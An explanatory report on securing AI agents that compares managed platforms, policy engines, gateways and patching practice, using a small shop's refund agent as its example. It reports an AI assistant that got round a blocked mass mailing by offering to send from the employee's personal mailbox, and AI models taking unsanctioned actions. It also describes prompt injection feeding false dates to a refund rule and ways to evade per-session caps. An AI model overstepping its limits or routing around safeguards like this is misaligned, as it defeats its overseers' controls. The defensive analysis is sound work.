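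The check is reliable only if the facts it uses are correct. The customer's membership level comes from the signed token, which the model cannot alter, but the details of the refund come from the model's tool call. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and reads that date from the tool call. A prompt injection could make the model submit last week's date for a two-year-old order, and the rule would not block the refund. The refund service therefore has to look up both the date and the amount in the order record, as the shop's code already does for the amount.

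Ordinary Cedar rules also evaluate each request on its own. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension, in an open-source language called Dogwood, for rules that depend on what happened earlier in a session. The shop could use it to permit a refund above $50 only if an approval for the same order and amount came back within the past hour. The approval tool would have to get that approval from an actual manager, because one recorded by the agent itself would also satisfy the rule.

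Dogwood can also cap a running total, but only within one session, and the caller supplies the session identifier. AWS says that a new session starts a new count. If the shop caps refunds at $100 per session, a fraudster who opens five sessions can obtain $500 without exceeding the cap in any of them. The shop needs its refund service to keep a total for each customer across sessions.

AgentCore's rate limits work across sessions because they can count by caller. They limit requests, tokens and connections, but not dollars. AWS designed them to let requests through if the limiter has a temporary fault, to avoid interrupting customers' service. Approval rules written as temporal policies are stricter, and when one is in force, any request without a session identifier fails.

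The gateway can run guardrails at the same point. Since June 2026 AWS has let customers add filters for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data to their policies. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes filters that give each message a confidence score, and the customer chooses the score at which to block. Lowering this threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more honest users. AWS suggests starting at a value such as 0.7 and watching days or weeks of real traffic before enforcing the policy.

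AWS offers a mode for this purpose that logs policy decisions but blocks nothing. Customers can set it for one policy or for the whole set, and the setting for the whole set overrides the one for a single policy, so a policy marked "active" can still have no effect. *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, a December 2025 test by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, found that a $2,000 refund went through and that the ordinary log did not show whether the policy would have allowed it. AWS now publishes a count of the requests for which each trial policy would have changed the decision. Someone still has to check that count and then turn on enforcement, and Orca Security's figures on default settings suggest that many customers never turn on optional controls.

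The kettle refund passes all of these checks, and it would pass even if the kettle had never been broken, because the policy has no information about the kettle. A false complaint about a $45 toaster would get through more easily, since no manager would see it. The refund limit caps the loss from each such false claim at $50 but does not detect any. To catch a pattern of false claims, the shop would need what any retailer needs, such as photographs, return postage and a list of customers who complain unusually often.

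#### The log record

AWS produces some records by default, but fewer than the shop would want after a disputed refund. It supplies metrics (totals and timings) for agents and gateways, but AWS customers must complete a one-time set-up before they can see traces. AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, can show who called the agent, when and from which network address, and a request number links that entry to other logs.

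With everything switched on, the shop could trace the complaint from login to payment and see which policy allowed the refund. The log does not prevent a bad refund, and it helps only if someone reads it while the money can still be recovered. It also omits anything that bypassed the gateway, such as a direct call to the refund service, unless that service keeps its own log.

### How the four platforms compare

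The other large providers have built similar chains, but they differ in which parts are on by default. Product names have changed recently, which makes older comparisons hard to follow.

Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service runs "prompt agents", which the customer defines through settings, and "hosted agents", for which the customer supplies a container. For a hosted agent, Microsoft fetches the container, provides the computing power and assigns the agent its own identity in Entra, the company's login and access system. Each session gets a sandbox that Microsoft isolates with a hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines.

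Microsoft says the identity feature, Entra Agent ID, is now generally available. It removes the need to store passwords in an agent's code or prompts. Microsoft explains that when the agent calls a tool, Foundry requests an access token for the system behind that tool and uses it for the call. Administrators can list all their agents in one place and apply access rules to them as they would to staff. Microsoft says the service also includes content filters, tracing and private networking.

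Google announced in April 2026 that Vertex AI, its existing AI platform, would become Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) describes the new platform as combining the older tools for choosing and building models with newer ones for orchestration, governance and security. Google has renamed Vertex AI Agent Engine to Agent Runtime in its documentation, though the old name survives in places. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced the general release of Agent Gateway in June 2026. Like AWS's gateway, it governs connections between agents and tools, and also those between users and agents and between one agent and another.

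Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview* lists a Managed Agents API for customers who don't want to write an agent loop. The API builds agents from a configuration and runs them in a managed sandbox. According to an older Google Cloud guide, the platform governs agents through identity, registries of agents and tools, and security.

Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents is the newest of the four, and its current documentation, *Claude Managed Agents overview*, still lists it as in beta. The customer defines an agent's model, instructions and tools once, then starts sessions from that definition. Each session runs in its own container, and the customer can set network rules for it. Vaults hold the credentials. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an extension of vaults to environment variables, the settings through which many programs receive their keys.

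The table compares the controls. "On by default" means the customer gets the control without doing anything. "Available" means the provider offers it, but the customer has to configure it or check that it is on. "Unclear" means there is no firm basis for a rating, so the control may still be present. No control is known to be absent from any of the platforms.

| Control | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Microsoft Foundry Agent Service | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Claude Managed Agents (beta) |
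|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | On by default: a microVM per session | On by default for hosted agents: a sandbox per session | On by default in the Managed Agents API; unclear for Agent Runtime | On by default: a container per session |
| Agent identity | On by default | On by default | Available | Unclear; vaults for credentials available |
| Tool policy | Available: rules on caller, arguments and earlier events | Available: access roles for each agent | Available: Agent Gateway | Available: choice of tools and network rules |
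| Guardrails | Available | Available: content filters | Unclear | Unclear |
| Logs | Metrics on by default; traces available | Available: traces and metrics | Traces on by default for new agents built with Google's own framework | Session transcripts on by default |
| Version pinning | Available: an endpoint tied to one version | Available: return to an earlier version | Unclear | Available: a version named for each session |
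| Customer-held encryption keys | Available | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Providers switch on isolation themselves more consistently than any other control. Customers would also find it the hardest control to build, and a provider can apply it without knowing what the agent is for. A tool policy, by contrast, depends on the business. A provider such as AWS cannot know that the shop wants a manager to see refunds above $50, so it cannot supply that rule in advance.

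Version pinning freezes the customer's part of the agent. AWS saves an unchangeable copy of each version of the agent's configuration, but the default address always leads to the newest one. A shop that wants to test a new version before its customers use it has to create a second address and tie it to the old version. In Claude Managed Agents, new sessions also use the latest version unless the caller names another, while running sessions keep the version they started with, according to the developer guide *Managed Agents*.

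Calling the encryption keys "customer-held" also overstates the customer's control. On AgentCore, AWS encrypts stored data with keys it owns unless the customer chooses its own key when creating a runtime. The customer can withdraw that key and see when someone uses it, but still relies on AWS because the key stays in AWS's key management service.

### What customers give up, and what providers reply

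Customers of a managed platform have to accept changes on the provider's schedule. In November 2026 AWS changed the defaults of its fully managed agent loop. Agents still using the defaults received a new recommended model, Claude Opus 5 in most regions, along with new instructions and built-in tools. AWS warns that these defaults "can evolve". A month earlier, it had automatically moved every customer from a flat price per short-term memory event to usage-based charges.

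AWS's reply is that customers can opt out of much of this. Any model, set of instructions or list of tools that a customer specifies overrides the defaults, so a careful team can prevent its agent from changing overnight. But customers can't opt out of changes to the access policies that AWS writes itself. The same release notes record that AWS rewrote one of these in November so that three permissions for issuing agents' tokens covered all resources. Customers learn of such changes by reading the notes. Customers of Claude Managed Agents face even more uncertainty, since the service is in beta and its interface can change before general release.

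Features can also be limited to certain regions. Temporal policies work in 16 of the 19 regions AWS lists, and Milan is one of the three exceptions. They require the gateway and its targets to be in the same account and region. A company that must keep its data in Italy could find the provider's best control unavailable there, whereas it could install its own software on any machine it rents.

Customers also see less of the machines that run their agents. If the refund agent slows down on AgentCore, the shop's developers can examine only their own code and the figures that AWS publishes. In November 2026 AWS added a measure of how much of each delay comes from the platform and how much from the agent. This is what customers most often ask, but the measure is available only for agents on the newer version of Runtime, which customers have to select. Microsoft promises that customers can see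 every decision an agent makes, but that promise does not cover the machines the agent runs on.

The most serious objection to managed platforms is that one fault in the isolation layer, the token vault or the gateway could expose or stop thousands of agents across many customers at once. Researchers have already found permission flaws in both Vertex AI and AgentCore. A flaw in LangGraph can also affect everyone who uses it, but an attacker has to find and enter each organisation's network separately. If the gateway fails, the shop can only wait or process refunds by hand.

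Providers have no complete answer to this, because sharing a platform makes the specialist team affordable. Their best reply is that they limit how far a fault can spread. Each AgentCore microVM contains a small server that manages the session. AWS says that misuse of this server can affect only that session, because the server has no access to other customers' work. This is a sound design for a shared service, but customers can't inspect the isolation layer, so they have to take the provider's and its auditors' word for how well it works.

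#### Open frameworks

Providers respond to worries about lock-in by saying that customers can bring their own code. AWS accepts any framework on Runtime, and Microsoft invites customers on its *Foundry Agent Service* page to use their preferred framework and model. Cedar and Dogwood are also open source, so a company could in principle take its policies with it if it leaves.

Managed platforms do not always support every framework equally. Google Cloud has three levels of support. It fully integrates its own Agent Development Kit, provides ready-made templates for LangGraph and LangChain, and leaves CrewAI users to adapt a template themselves. This affects security because the tracing that Google switched on by default in June applies to agents built with its own kit. Customers who choose an open framework to stay independent may have to set up features like this themselves.

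Openness also moves some responsibility back to the customer. Microsoft warns that customers who connect hosted agents to third-party models, servers or other agents do so at their own risk, and must check for themselves whether data leaves their compliance boundary.

Because AgentCore supports open frameworks, the shop could move its refund agent's LangGraph code to another cloud. But it would have to replace every AgentCore control it had used, so the platform's safety features also make it harder to leave.

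#### Sandboxes that the customer runs

Some providers now let customers supply the machines. In August 2026 AWS introduced a version of Runtime called Instances. AWS starts, scales and removes the machines, but they run inside the customer's own cloud account. Sessions can last up to 14 days, and the data stays in that account. This suits long jobs and companies with strict rules about where data is stored.

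The microVM's protections do not necessarily carry over to this option. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* states that the security and encryption model differs from that of microVMs. Several agents can share one machine, and the owner can choose to run them with elevated privileges, which are off by default. A customer who moves the refund agent there to gain control also takes back some of the work of isolating sessions from each other.

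Anthropic offers self-hosted sandboxes, in which the agent's tools run on the customer's infrastructure while Anthropic runs the agent loop. The payment system and the order database can then stay on a private network, but Anthropic still keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. If the agent reads a buyer's address from the private database, the address can end up in a transcript that Anthropic holds. A hospital that is not allowed to send records to an outside company would therefore gain little from running the sandbox itself.

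The shop with five developers has no such rule to satisfy, and it already sends its customers' complaints to a hosted model. It could reasonably accept the provider's schedule and the small chance of a shared failure in exchange for isolation it would not have built itself and a team that answers alerts on Sundays. It should still write the refund policy before it moves the agent, because the platform would enforce a permissive rule as reliably as a strict one.

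## The case for one set of controls over both

The shop needs a limit on refunds wherever its agent runs. Some security firms and software makers therefore think the choice between self-managed and managed agents matters less than whether a company knows about every agent it has, gives each one only the permissions it needs and checks them all against the same rules.

In *State of AI in the Cloud 2026*, Wiz asks security teams to treat AI as core infrastructure and cover it with their existing cloud security and identity programmes. Microsoft, like AWS, objects to scattered rules, and adds that a team that changes frameworks has to rewrite them. Wiz and Microsoft both have something to gain from this view. Wiz sells software that inspects many clouds at once, and Microsoft publishes guides for running its free control software on Azure, its own cloud.

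### Agents in several places

The main argument for common controls is that companies mix hosting arrangements, so one platform's controls rarely cover all their agents. In Docker's survey, 79% of respondents ran agents in two or more environments. Public clouds were the most common (51%), followed by the company's own premises (40%) and serverless platforms (32%), where a provider runs code on demand.

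Docker counted the environments where agents run, though, not who operates them. A company that runs its own agents both in a public cloud and in its own data centre would count towards the 79% without using a managed platform. The three environments also can't be the full list, because their shares add up to only 123%. If 79% of respondents use at least two environments and the others use one, the total must be at least 179%.

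VentureBeat's survey provides more direct evidence. The median enterprise in it used three agent products at once, each with its own controls. Teams also seem to want something that works across products. In Docker's survey, 43% named gateways or routers for model and tool calls among their main tools for building agents, which tied with rented graphics processors as the most common answer.

Even the shop could end up with both self-managed and managed agents. It might keep the refund agent in its own container and add a second agent, defined on AgentCore, that offers credits for late deliveries. The shop's payout limit would then be set in two places, its own code and a policy on AWS. If the shop lowered one limit after a spate of fraud and forgot the other, fraudsters would soon find the agent with the higher limit.

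### A register, a gateway and a policy engine

A register lists each of a company's agents, along with its owner, its purpose, where it runs, the identity it uses and the tools it can call. The owner is a named person who can answer questions about the agent and switch it off.

A register goes out of date if it depends on people remembering to fill it in. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running. It also recommends that systems refuse any agent or key missing from the register.

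A gateway like AgentCore's, but separate from any platform, could sit between both of the shop's agents and the models and tools they call. For each request, it would identify the agent and look it up in the register. A policy engine, the program that applies the written rules, would then determine whether the gateway should forward the request, and the gateway would log every decision.

The gateway would allow the $60 kettle refund because the register lists the agent and the amount is below the limit. It would refuse the same refund from a test copy of the agent that a developer had left running, because the register doesn't list that copy.

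The policy engine can also run inside each agent's program, without a gateway. This is faster and needs no extra server, but an intruder who takes over the agent can then reach the engine.

### One rule in the Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced a free, open-source set of seven packages in April. They include a policy engine, cryptographic identities for agents, an emergency shutdown for agents and checks on plugins. The toolkit attaches to the extension points of frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, it runs on AWS, Google's cloud and a company's own machines, and it works without a network connection.

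In the format that Microsoft's *Policy Engine* sets out, the shop could cap refunds at $500 like this:

```yaml
rules:
  - name: refund-cap
    condition:
      field: refund_amount
      operator: gt
      value: 500
    action: deny
    priority: 100
    message: Refunds above $500 need a different process
defaults:
  action: allow
```

Before the agent calls the refund tool, the shop's code gives the engine a set of facts, including the tool's name and the amount. The engine checks the rules in order of priority and applies the first one that matches. $900 is greater than 500 ("gt"), so the engine refuses the refund and records the rule, the facts and the time. The $60 kettle refund matches no rule, so the default applies and the refund goes ahead.

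This rule won't apply if the field it checks is missing, because Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, treats a missing field as a failure to match. If the shop's code calls the field "amount" instead of "refund_amount", a $9,000 refund goes through. Developers could easily make this mistake, because they have to add the refund amount themselves. Microsoft's ready-made connector for its own agent framework passes the engine only the agent, the message and the time.

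A safer policy denies everything by default, except calls in which "refund_amount" is at most 500 and calls to the order-lookup tool, which it allows by name. A refund call with no amount is therefore denied. Each rule can test only one field, so the shop should not use "refund_amount" in calls to any other tool. As on AgentCore, the amount must come from the order record, not the model.

The toolkit can also apply limits across several agents. In an example from *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026), three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls within a minute, which together exceed a shared limit of 100, so the engine slows them down. The shop could in principle count refund dollars the same way and give both its agents one budget. But the engine adds up only what each agent's software reports, so refunds from an agent that reports nothing would not count toward the budget.

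#### How far one rule travels

In a large company, the security department can put rules in a top-level folder and let teams add their own below it. Under the draft specification, a team cannot replace a central "deny" rule with an "allow" rule of the same name, even if the "allow" rule has a higher priority. But a team can declare that its own file inherits nothing, which removes every central rule. The company therefore has to control who can edit these files, so that teams cannot opt out of the common rules.

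The rules are also less portable than they would need to be for common controls. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a connector for another agent framework, and the rules in it use different fields from those in Microsoft's own format. A company with agents on both would have to write the refund cap twice.

Microsoft has proposed the Agent Control Specification as a remedy, and the next version of the toolkit will adopt it. A single file specifies when the agent's software consults the policy engine, at up to eight points between startup and shutdown, and what facts it provides. In Microsoft's example, the file stops an email agent from writing to outside recipients, and versions of the software in two programming languages produce the same decision.

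The toolkit still can't run inside an agent whose loop a provider runs, unless the provider offers a place to attach it. The shop's late-delivery agent would need a gateway or AWS's own policies. The toolkit accepts rules in Cedar, which AWS's policies also use, so the shop could write both limits in one language. But the shop would still have to supply the same facts under the same names in both places.

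### What national cyber agencies advise

Guidance from the six agencies, which have no product to sell, supports common controls. The agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of as a separate discipline. They also recommend that a central policy decision point check every request an agent makes while it runs.

One of their scenarios shows why a single check at start-up is not enough. A company connects another supplier's scheduling tool to its customer-support agent without reviewing the tool's permissions. An attacker takes over the tool, and the agent keeps relying on approvals it stored at start-up. The attacker can then change customer accounts and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. This could happen on the company's own machines or on a provider's.

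The agencies divide their advice by role, among developers, vendors and operators, and not by where an agent runs. The two arrangements still leave the shop with different amounts of work, because it has to follow all the advice for developers itself with its own LangGraph agent but would share that work with AWS on AgentCore. The agencies did not compare the security of the two arrangements, so their guidance doesn't show that the choice of hosting makes little difference to security.

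They are also stricter than most sellers of agents, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should require human approval for high-impact actions. A refund agent that reads customers' addresses and pays out money fits poorly with this advice, even if a manager approves the larger refunds.

Later guidance has a similar emphasis. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed minimum permissions, human approval, monitoring and checks on outside tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August, after AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions in several incidents. Formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

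The British advice comes closest to distinguishing agents by how they are hosted. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC proposes a scale of isolation, from agents that share a machine with other work to agents on dedicated hardware. The scale measures how separate an agent is from other work, regardless of who operates the machine. The shop's refund agent would score poorly if it shared its container with other programs, but could score well on dedicated hardware.

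### Agents that never reach the gateway

Many agents now run inside business software. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) gives the examples of Claude inside Salesforce and Copilot inside Microsoft 365. Such an agent can read customer records and write comments on a case without sending anything through the gateway of the company that uses it.

The article describes an employee who asked an AI assistant to start a mass mailing, which the company's system stopped because it had too many recipients. The assistant was also connected to the employee's personal mailbox and offered to send the messages from there. The employee agreed without noticing the difference. No attacker was involved. The remedy was a rule that blocks any attempt to reach more than fifty outside domains, but the company could place that rule only once it knew what the assistant was connected to.

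The article also claims that the agents a company hosts itself are the fewest and the slowest growing. It gives no count, and Wiz's scans found self-hosted agent software in more than half of organisations. The underlying objection is still correct, and it also applies to programmers' own machines. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an attacker who hijacked a coding assistant on a developer's workstation. The assistant recommended a poisoned package, and a worm then spread across about 100 of the company's code repositories. A gateway in front of the company's cloud agents would not have stopped this, because the assistant ran on the workstation.

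Supporters of common controls can reply that the register should include these agents even if their traffic never passes through the gateway. Someone can then review what each agent is connected to and restrict it through the business software's own permissions. A company can also enforce some rules in the services that agents call. If the shop's refund service rejects refunds above $500, the limit applies to every agent that calls it, including an assistant inside the shop's help-desk software. But if that assistant issues store credit through a feature of the help-desk software, the shop depends on whatever limits the vendor provides.

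### A failure shared by every agent

A gateway that handles all of a company's agents is an attractive target for attackers, as the compromise of the LiteLLM gateway package in March 2026 showed. It can also break, and then neither of the shop's agents could pay customers.

The alternative is to let requests through during a fault, which leaves them without controls until the fault is fixed. Microsoft's draft specification requires the engine to refuse an action if the engine fails while checking it. But the draft is inconsistent about rules that a separate engine evaluates, such as those written in Cedar. One passage requires a refusal if that engine fails, while another tells the toolkit to skip it and apply the default if no other engine answers. In that case, a company that sets the default to "deny" gets a refusal under either passage.

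Running the engine inside each agent avoids the shared server. Microsoft measures a rule check at under 0.1 milliseconds, although identity checks and network delays can add 5 to 50 milliseconds to messages between agents on different machines. The draft warns that a compromised agent could tamper with the facts it gives an engine running in its own process, and recommends a separate process or signed facts where security matters most. For payments, a separate process on the agent's own machine would be a reasonable compromise. A mistaken rule could still reach every agent at once, so the company should test new rules on a few agents first.

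The Hacker News accepts that gateways are useful and objects only to relying on one component as the whole strategy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend several overlapping controls. For the shop, this means keeping the refund limit in the refund service even after adding it to a policy engine.

### Who runs the controls

The toolkit is software that customers install rather than a managed service, so they have to maintain it. Microsoft warns that if a developer connects it but forgets to load any rules, the engine allows everything, while the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". The toolkit includes a command that checks for this mistake, but customers have to run it themselves.

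A correctly configured engine has gaps too. The toolkit checks each action separately, so an agent with permission to read a customer database and to post messages could copy the customer list into a public channel. Microsoft says it is working on rules for sequences of actions. Until those rules are available, the company has to find dangerous combinations of tools itself, and the register is a good place to look.

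The work is easier to justify for a company like the bank with forty agents, where one team could maintain the rules for all of them. Microsoft concedes that the full toolkit may be excessive for simple uses and lets customers install the policy engine alone. The shop has only two agents and could manage with a one-page register and the limit in its refund service. If it installs a gateway, it will have to keep up with security fixes for both the gateway and LangGraph.

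## Which arrangement gets security fixes applied sooner

A managed platform can shorten the wait for fixes to the operating system and to any agent loop that the provider wrote. It helps much less with flaws in LangGraph or other libraries that customers bring, because customers still have to update those themselves. How much this matters depends on how soon attackers use a new flaw. The first known attack came after 20 hours in one recent case and after more than six months in another.

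### One fix, from publication to the refund agent

Late on 23 December 2025, GitHub published a CVE record for a serious flaw in langchain-core. LangGraph depends on this library, so the shop's refund agent contains it even though nobody at the shop chose to install it. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), LangChain's code for saving objects as text failed to separate LangChain's own markers from users' data. A program that later loaded the text could treat an outsider's data as a trusted object. An attacker could use the flaw to steal secrets, according to the official CVE record, MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025).

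LangChain had already fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, so even teams on the older series could get the fix without a major upgrade. The shop would still have to apply the update itself.

Someone has to notice the flaw before the shop can fix it. A scanner that compares the shop's lock file with new CVE records could raise an alert overnight. Without one, the shop depends on a developer reading security news two days before Christmas. That developer also has to judge how urgent the fix is, and the official scores differ. GitHub rated the flaw 9.3 (critical), while NVD's score is 8.2 (high), according to GCVE, another public database of flaws. NVD did not add its analysis until 13 January, so a team that waited for it would have lost three weeks.

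The developer then checks whether LangGraph accepts the new version of langchain-core. Frameworks usually accept a range of versions, and if the fixed one is in that range, the shop can update immediately. Otherwise it has to wait for a new LangGraph release. Users of Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, sometimes have to wait for a new Langflow release because Langflow contains LangChain code. The notes for Langflow 1.9.3, titled *Security Release*, list an updated LangChain library among the security fixes.

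Next the developer puts the new version and its checksum in the lock file and runs the tests. The fix changes how LangChain saves objects, and the refund agent saves its state whenever it waits for a manager. One test should therefore check that a refund paused under the old version can resume under the new one. If the tests pass, the shop rebuilds the container, deploys it and stops the old containers, which remain vulnerable while they run. If an intruder may already have used the flaw, the shop must also replace every key the agent could read, because an update does not cancel a stolen key.

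| Step | Framework the shop runs itself | Shop's framework code in a managed runtime | Agent defined and run on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the flaw and judge its urgency | Shop | Shop | Provider for the agent loop; shop for code it adds |
| Release a fixed library | Library's maintainers | Library's maintainers | Provider, or the maintainers of libraries it uses |
| Update the lock file | Shop | Shop | Provider for the loop; shop for code it adds |
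| Test | Shop | Shop | Provider for the loop; shop for its own refund rules |
| Rebuild the container | Shop | Shop on AgentCore; provider on LangChain's cloud | Provider; shop for any container it brings |
| Deploy | Shop | Shop starts it; provider supplies the machines | Provider for the loop; shop for code it adds |

A managed runtime would therefore have saved the shop very little work on this flaw. It could even have added a risk, because if the shop had tied one of its AgentCore addresses to an old version for stability, that address would still lead to the vulnerable code after the update.

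The shop would not have had to update langchain-core if it had defined its agent on the platform. But its MCP server and refund service are separate programs with their own libraries, and the shop has to patch those wherever the agent runs.

### What Orca's figures measure

In Orca Security's data, the most widely quoted on unpatched AI software, 81.2% of organisations with AI packages had at least one known flaw in those packages, and 74.1% had at least one critical flaw. The average CVSS severity score rose from 6.9 in Orca's 2024 report to 8.79. Of 104,390 alerts with an available fix, 104,284 (99.9%) were open. Orca concludes that defenders apply about one in a thousand available fixes. Help Net Security reported the figure under the headline *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched*.

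This conclusion probably doesn't follow from the count. Orca describes the 104,390 as alerts "that could be closed today", and security scanners commonly drop an alert once the flawed version is gone. If Orca's total excludes alerts that customers have already resolved, nearly all the rest will be open however fast they work. Suppose the shop fixes fifty flaws in a year, each within two days, and two more appear on the morning of the scan. The scan would find two fixable alerts, both open, giving the shop an unpatched rate of 100%. To measure speed, Orca would have to record when each alert opened and closed.

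Other numbers in the same report suggest that customers do update. PyTorch, a library for training and running models, is installed at 63.8% of AI adopters, and Orca's table of packages with at least one known flaw lists it at 42.5%. If the second figure counts organisations with a vulnerable copy, about a third of PyTorch's users had none. The same calculation gives 26% for TensorFlow and 42% for ONNX, two other machine-learning packages. Some of these organisations may have installed the software recently, but shares this large would be unlikely if almost nobody patched.

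The figures also have little bearing on agents. Pillow, which handles images, has the most widespread flaws, followed by numpy and scikit-learn, which do general mathematics and statistics. LangChain, in fourth place, is the only package in the top ten made mainly for building applications around language models. A medium-severity numpy flaw from 2021, one of the most common, is still present at 46.9% of AI adopters. The refund agent calls a hosted model and processes no images, so a lean container for it would leave out most of these libraries.

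Orca does count alerts for some newer agent software, with 678 for the package that connects LangChain to OpenAI's models and 1,131 for the three most affected MCP development kits. Both counts are far below 104,390, though the kits are much younger than numpy.

Orca gives the wrong CVE number for a critical flaw in langchain-core, which it lists at 21.3% of AI adopters. It uses CVE-2025-68665, but NVD's *CVE-2025-68665 Detail* shows that this number belongs to a similar flaw in LangChain's JavaScript package. The flaw in langchain-core, the Python package in the shop's container, is CVE-2025-68664. A developer who searched for Orca's number would find the wrong fixed versions.

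#### Public exploits

Orca also reports that 50.1% of alerts have a public exploit, up from 0.2% in 2024, and treats these exploits as working tools that attackers have. Because the percentage is a share of alerts rather than of distinct flaws, a single exploit for a library that nearly everyone has installed would count thousands of times.

Many public exploits also do not work. The security firm VulnCheck, which sells data on exploits and attacks, linked much of the 2025 growth in public exploits to AI-written code, some of it nonfunctional or misleading. By mid-August 2026, its researchers had manually reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the researchers most often rejected GitHub repositories because they contained no exploit code. In *2026 State of AI Security*, Woo (2026) gives Orca's advice to rank fixes by whether an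 exploit exists and not only by CVSS score. This is better than using the score alone, but a team that trusts every public exploit will still spend time on repositories that contain no exploit.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Evidence of actual attacks is a better guide. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared between January and June. That equals 1.4% of the number of flaws published in those six months, down from 2.7% in late 2023.

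The 1.4% figure suggests that most of Orca's open alerts will never lead to an attack, and that a team short of time should work out which ones could. It is not the chance that attackers will ever use a given flaw, because it compares attacks on both old and new flaws with the number of new flaws published. At least 148 of the 495 flaws were more than a year old when the evidence appeared. The figure also covers all software, and only 28 of the 495 flaws were in AI products.

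VulnCheck's breakdown by age shows how much speed would help:

| First evidence of attack | Flaws | Share of the 495 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) cites a median of about 20 days for organisations to deploy a patch. A company that always patched within 20 days would have fixed about 61% of these flaws before attackers exploited them. No patching schedule would have been fast enough for another 23%, whether the company or a provider applied the patches.

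A faster arrangement would make a difference for the remaining 15%, and the time available is shrinking. VulnCheck's median time from publication to the first evidence of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The US cyber security agency CISA now recommends patching in as little as three days when a flaw meets criteria such as known attacks, easy automation or exposure to the internet.

The exploited AI products VulnCheck names include Langflow, Flowise, LiteLLM, n8n and Ollama, but not LangGraph. Many of these are servers with their own web page or interface, which strangers can find by scanning the internet. LangGraph is a library inside a program, so an attacker usually has to go through whatever the program's owner has built around it.

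### Langflow and Flowise

On 17 March 2026, Langflow's maintainers published an advisory about a flaw that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. Sysdig, which sells intrusion-detection software, set up decoy servers with the flaw and recorded the first attack about 20 hours after the advisory. No exploit had been published on GitHub by then, so the attackers had probably worked from the advisory. Within another five hours, one attacker was copying keys and passwords from a decoy.

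Updating promptly did not help, because the update did not fix the flaw. The US database and GitHub's list of advisories both gave version 1.8.2 as fixed, but *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* (Engelberg and Ouzan, 2026) reports that a public exploit still worked on that version on 26 March. The fix came in version 1.9.0, which CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates to 14 April, four weeks after the advisory. A team that updated in March could have seen its scanner close the alert and still been open to attack for weeks.

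Teams that ran Langflow themselves had other ways to protect it. Engelberg and Ouzan found that an unfinished nightly build resisted the attack. Sysdig advised blocking the affected function and never exposing Langflow directly to the internet. A team whose network rules already kept strangers out would have faced much less risk. A provider hosting Langflow could have blocked the function for every customer at once, but its customers would have had to rely on it to do so.

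AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists fourteen flaws in versions up to 1.10.3. For several flaws in those versions, the only remedy that IBM (2026), which now maintains Langflow, offered in August was upgrading to 1.11.0 or later. On 28 October IBM announced four more flaws, two of them rated 9.8 and exploitable without an account. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Langflow* that only version 1.13.0 was safe from them. Anyone who kept Langflow patched from April to the end of October needed at least three major rounds of testing and deployment.

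Attackers also returned to older flaws. In late August, CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from its users, saw 275 internet addresses try to exploit a flaw in Langflow. Langflow's maintainers had fixed it in version 1.7.1, which was already out of date in March. The flaw can expose the key that signs Langflow's login tokens. An intruder who has copied the key can keep using it after the upgrade, so CrowdSec tells users to replace the key as well as upgrade.

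Users of Flowise, a similar tool, had far more time to update. According to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*, Flowise's maintainers fixed a critical flaw in version 3.0.6, released in September 2025. VulnCheck did not see the first attack until April 2026, so even a team that updated once a quarter would have installed the fix by then. The activity appeared to come from a single internet address. SecurityWeek reports that 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers were reachable from the internet, though nobody knew how many still had the flaw.

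For the langchain-core flaw, GCVE lists only a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack is possible. The shop's developers could therefore have waited until January to update without obvious harm, but they could not have known that on 23 December.

### A poisoned update

Installing every new version immediately also carries a risk. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling different models, to Python's public package index, PyPI. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they used an access token belonging to the real project, obtained after an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that the project used. This contradicts Orca's description of the attack as typosquatting, which means publishing a fake package under a name that resembles a real one. The malicious releases carried LiteLLM's own name, so checking the spelling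 would not have protected developers.

The malware searched for credentials and sent them to the attackers. The official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), lists private login keys among the targets. PyPI says the malware ran during installation, while the advisory says it ran when a program loaded the library. If PyPI is right, just rebuilding a container could have exposed the build machine's keys, which often give permission to deploy to the cloud.

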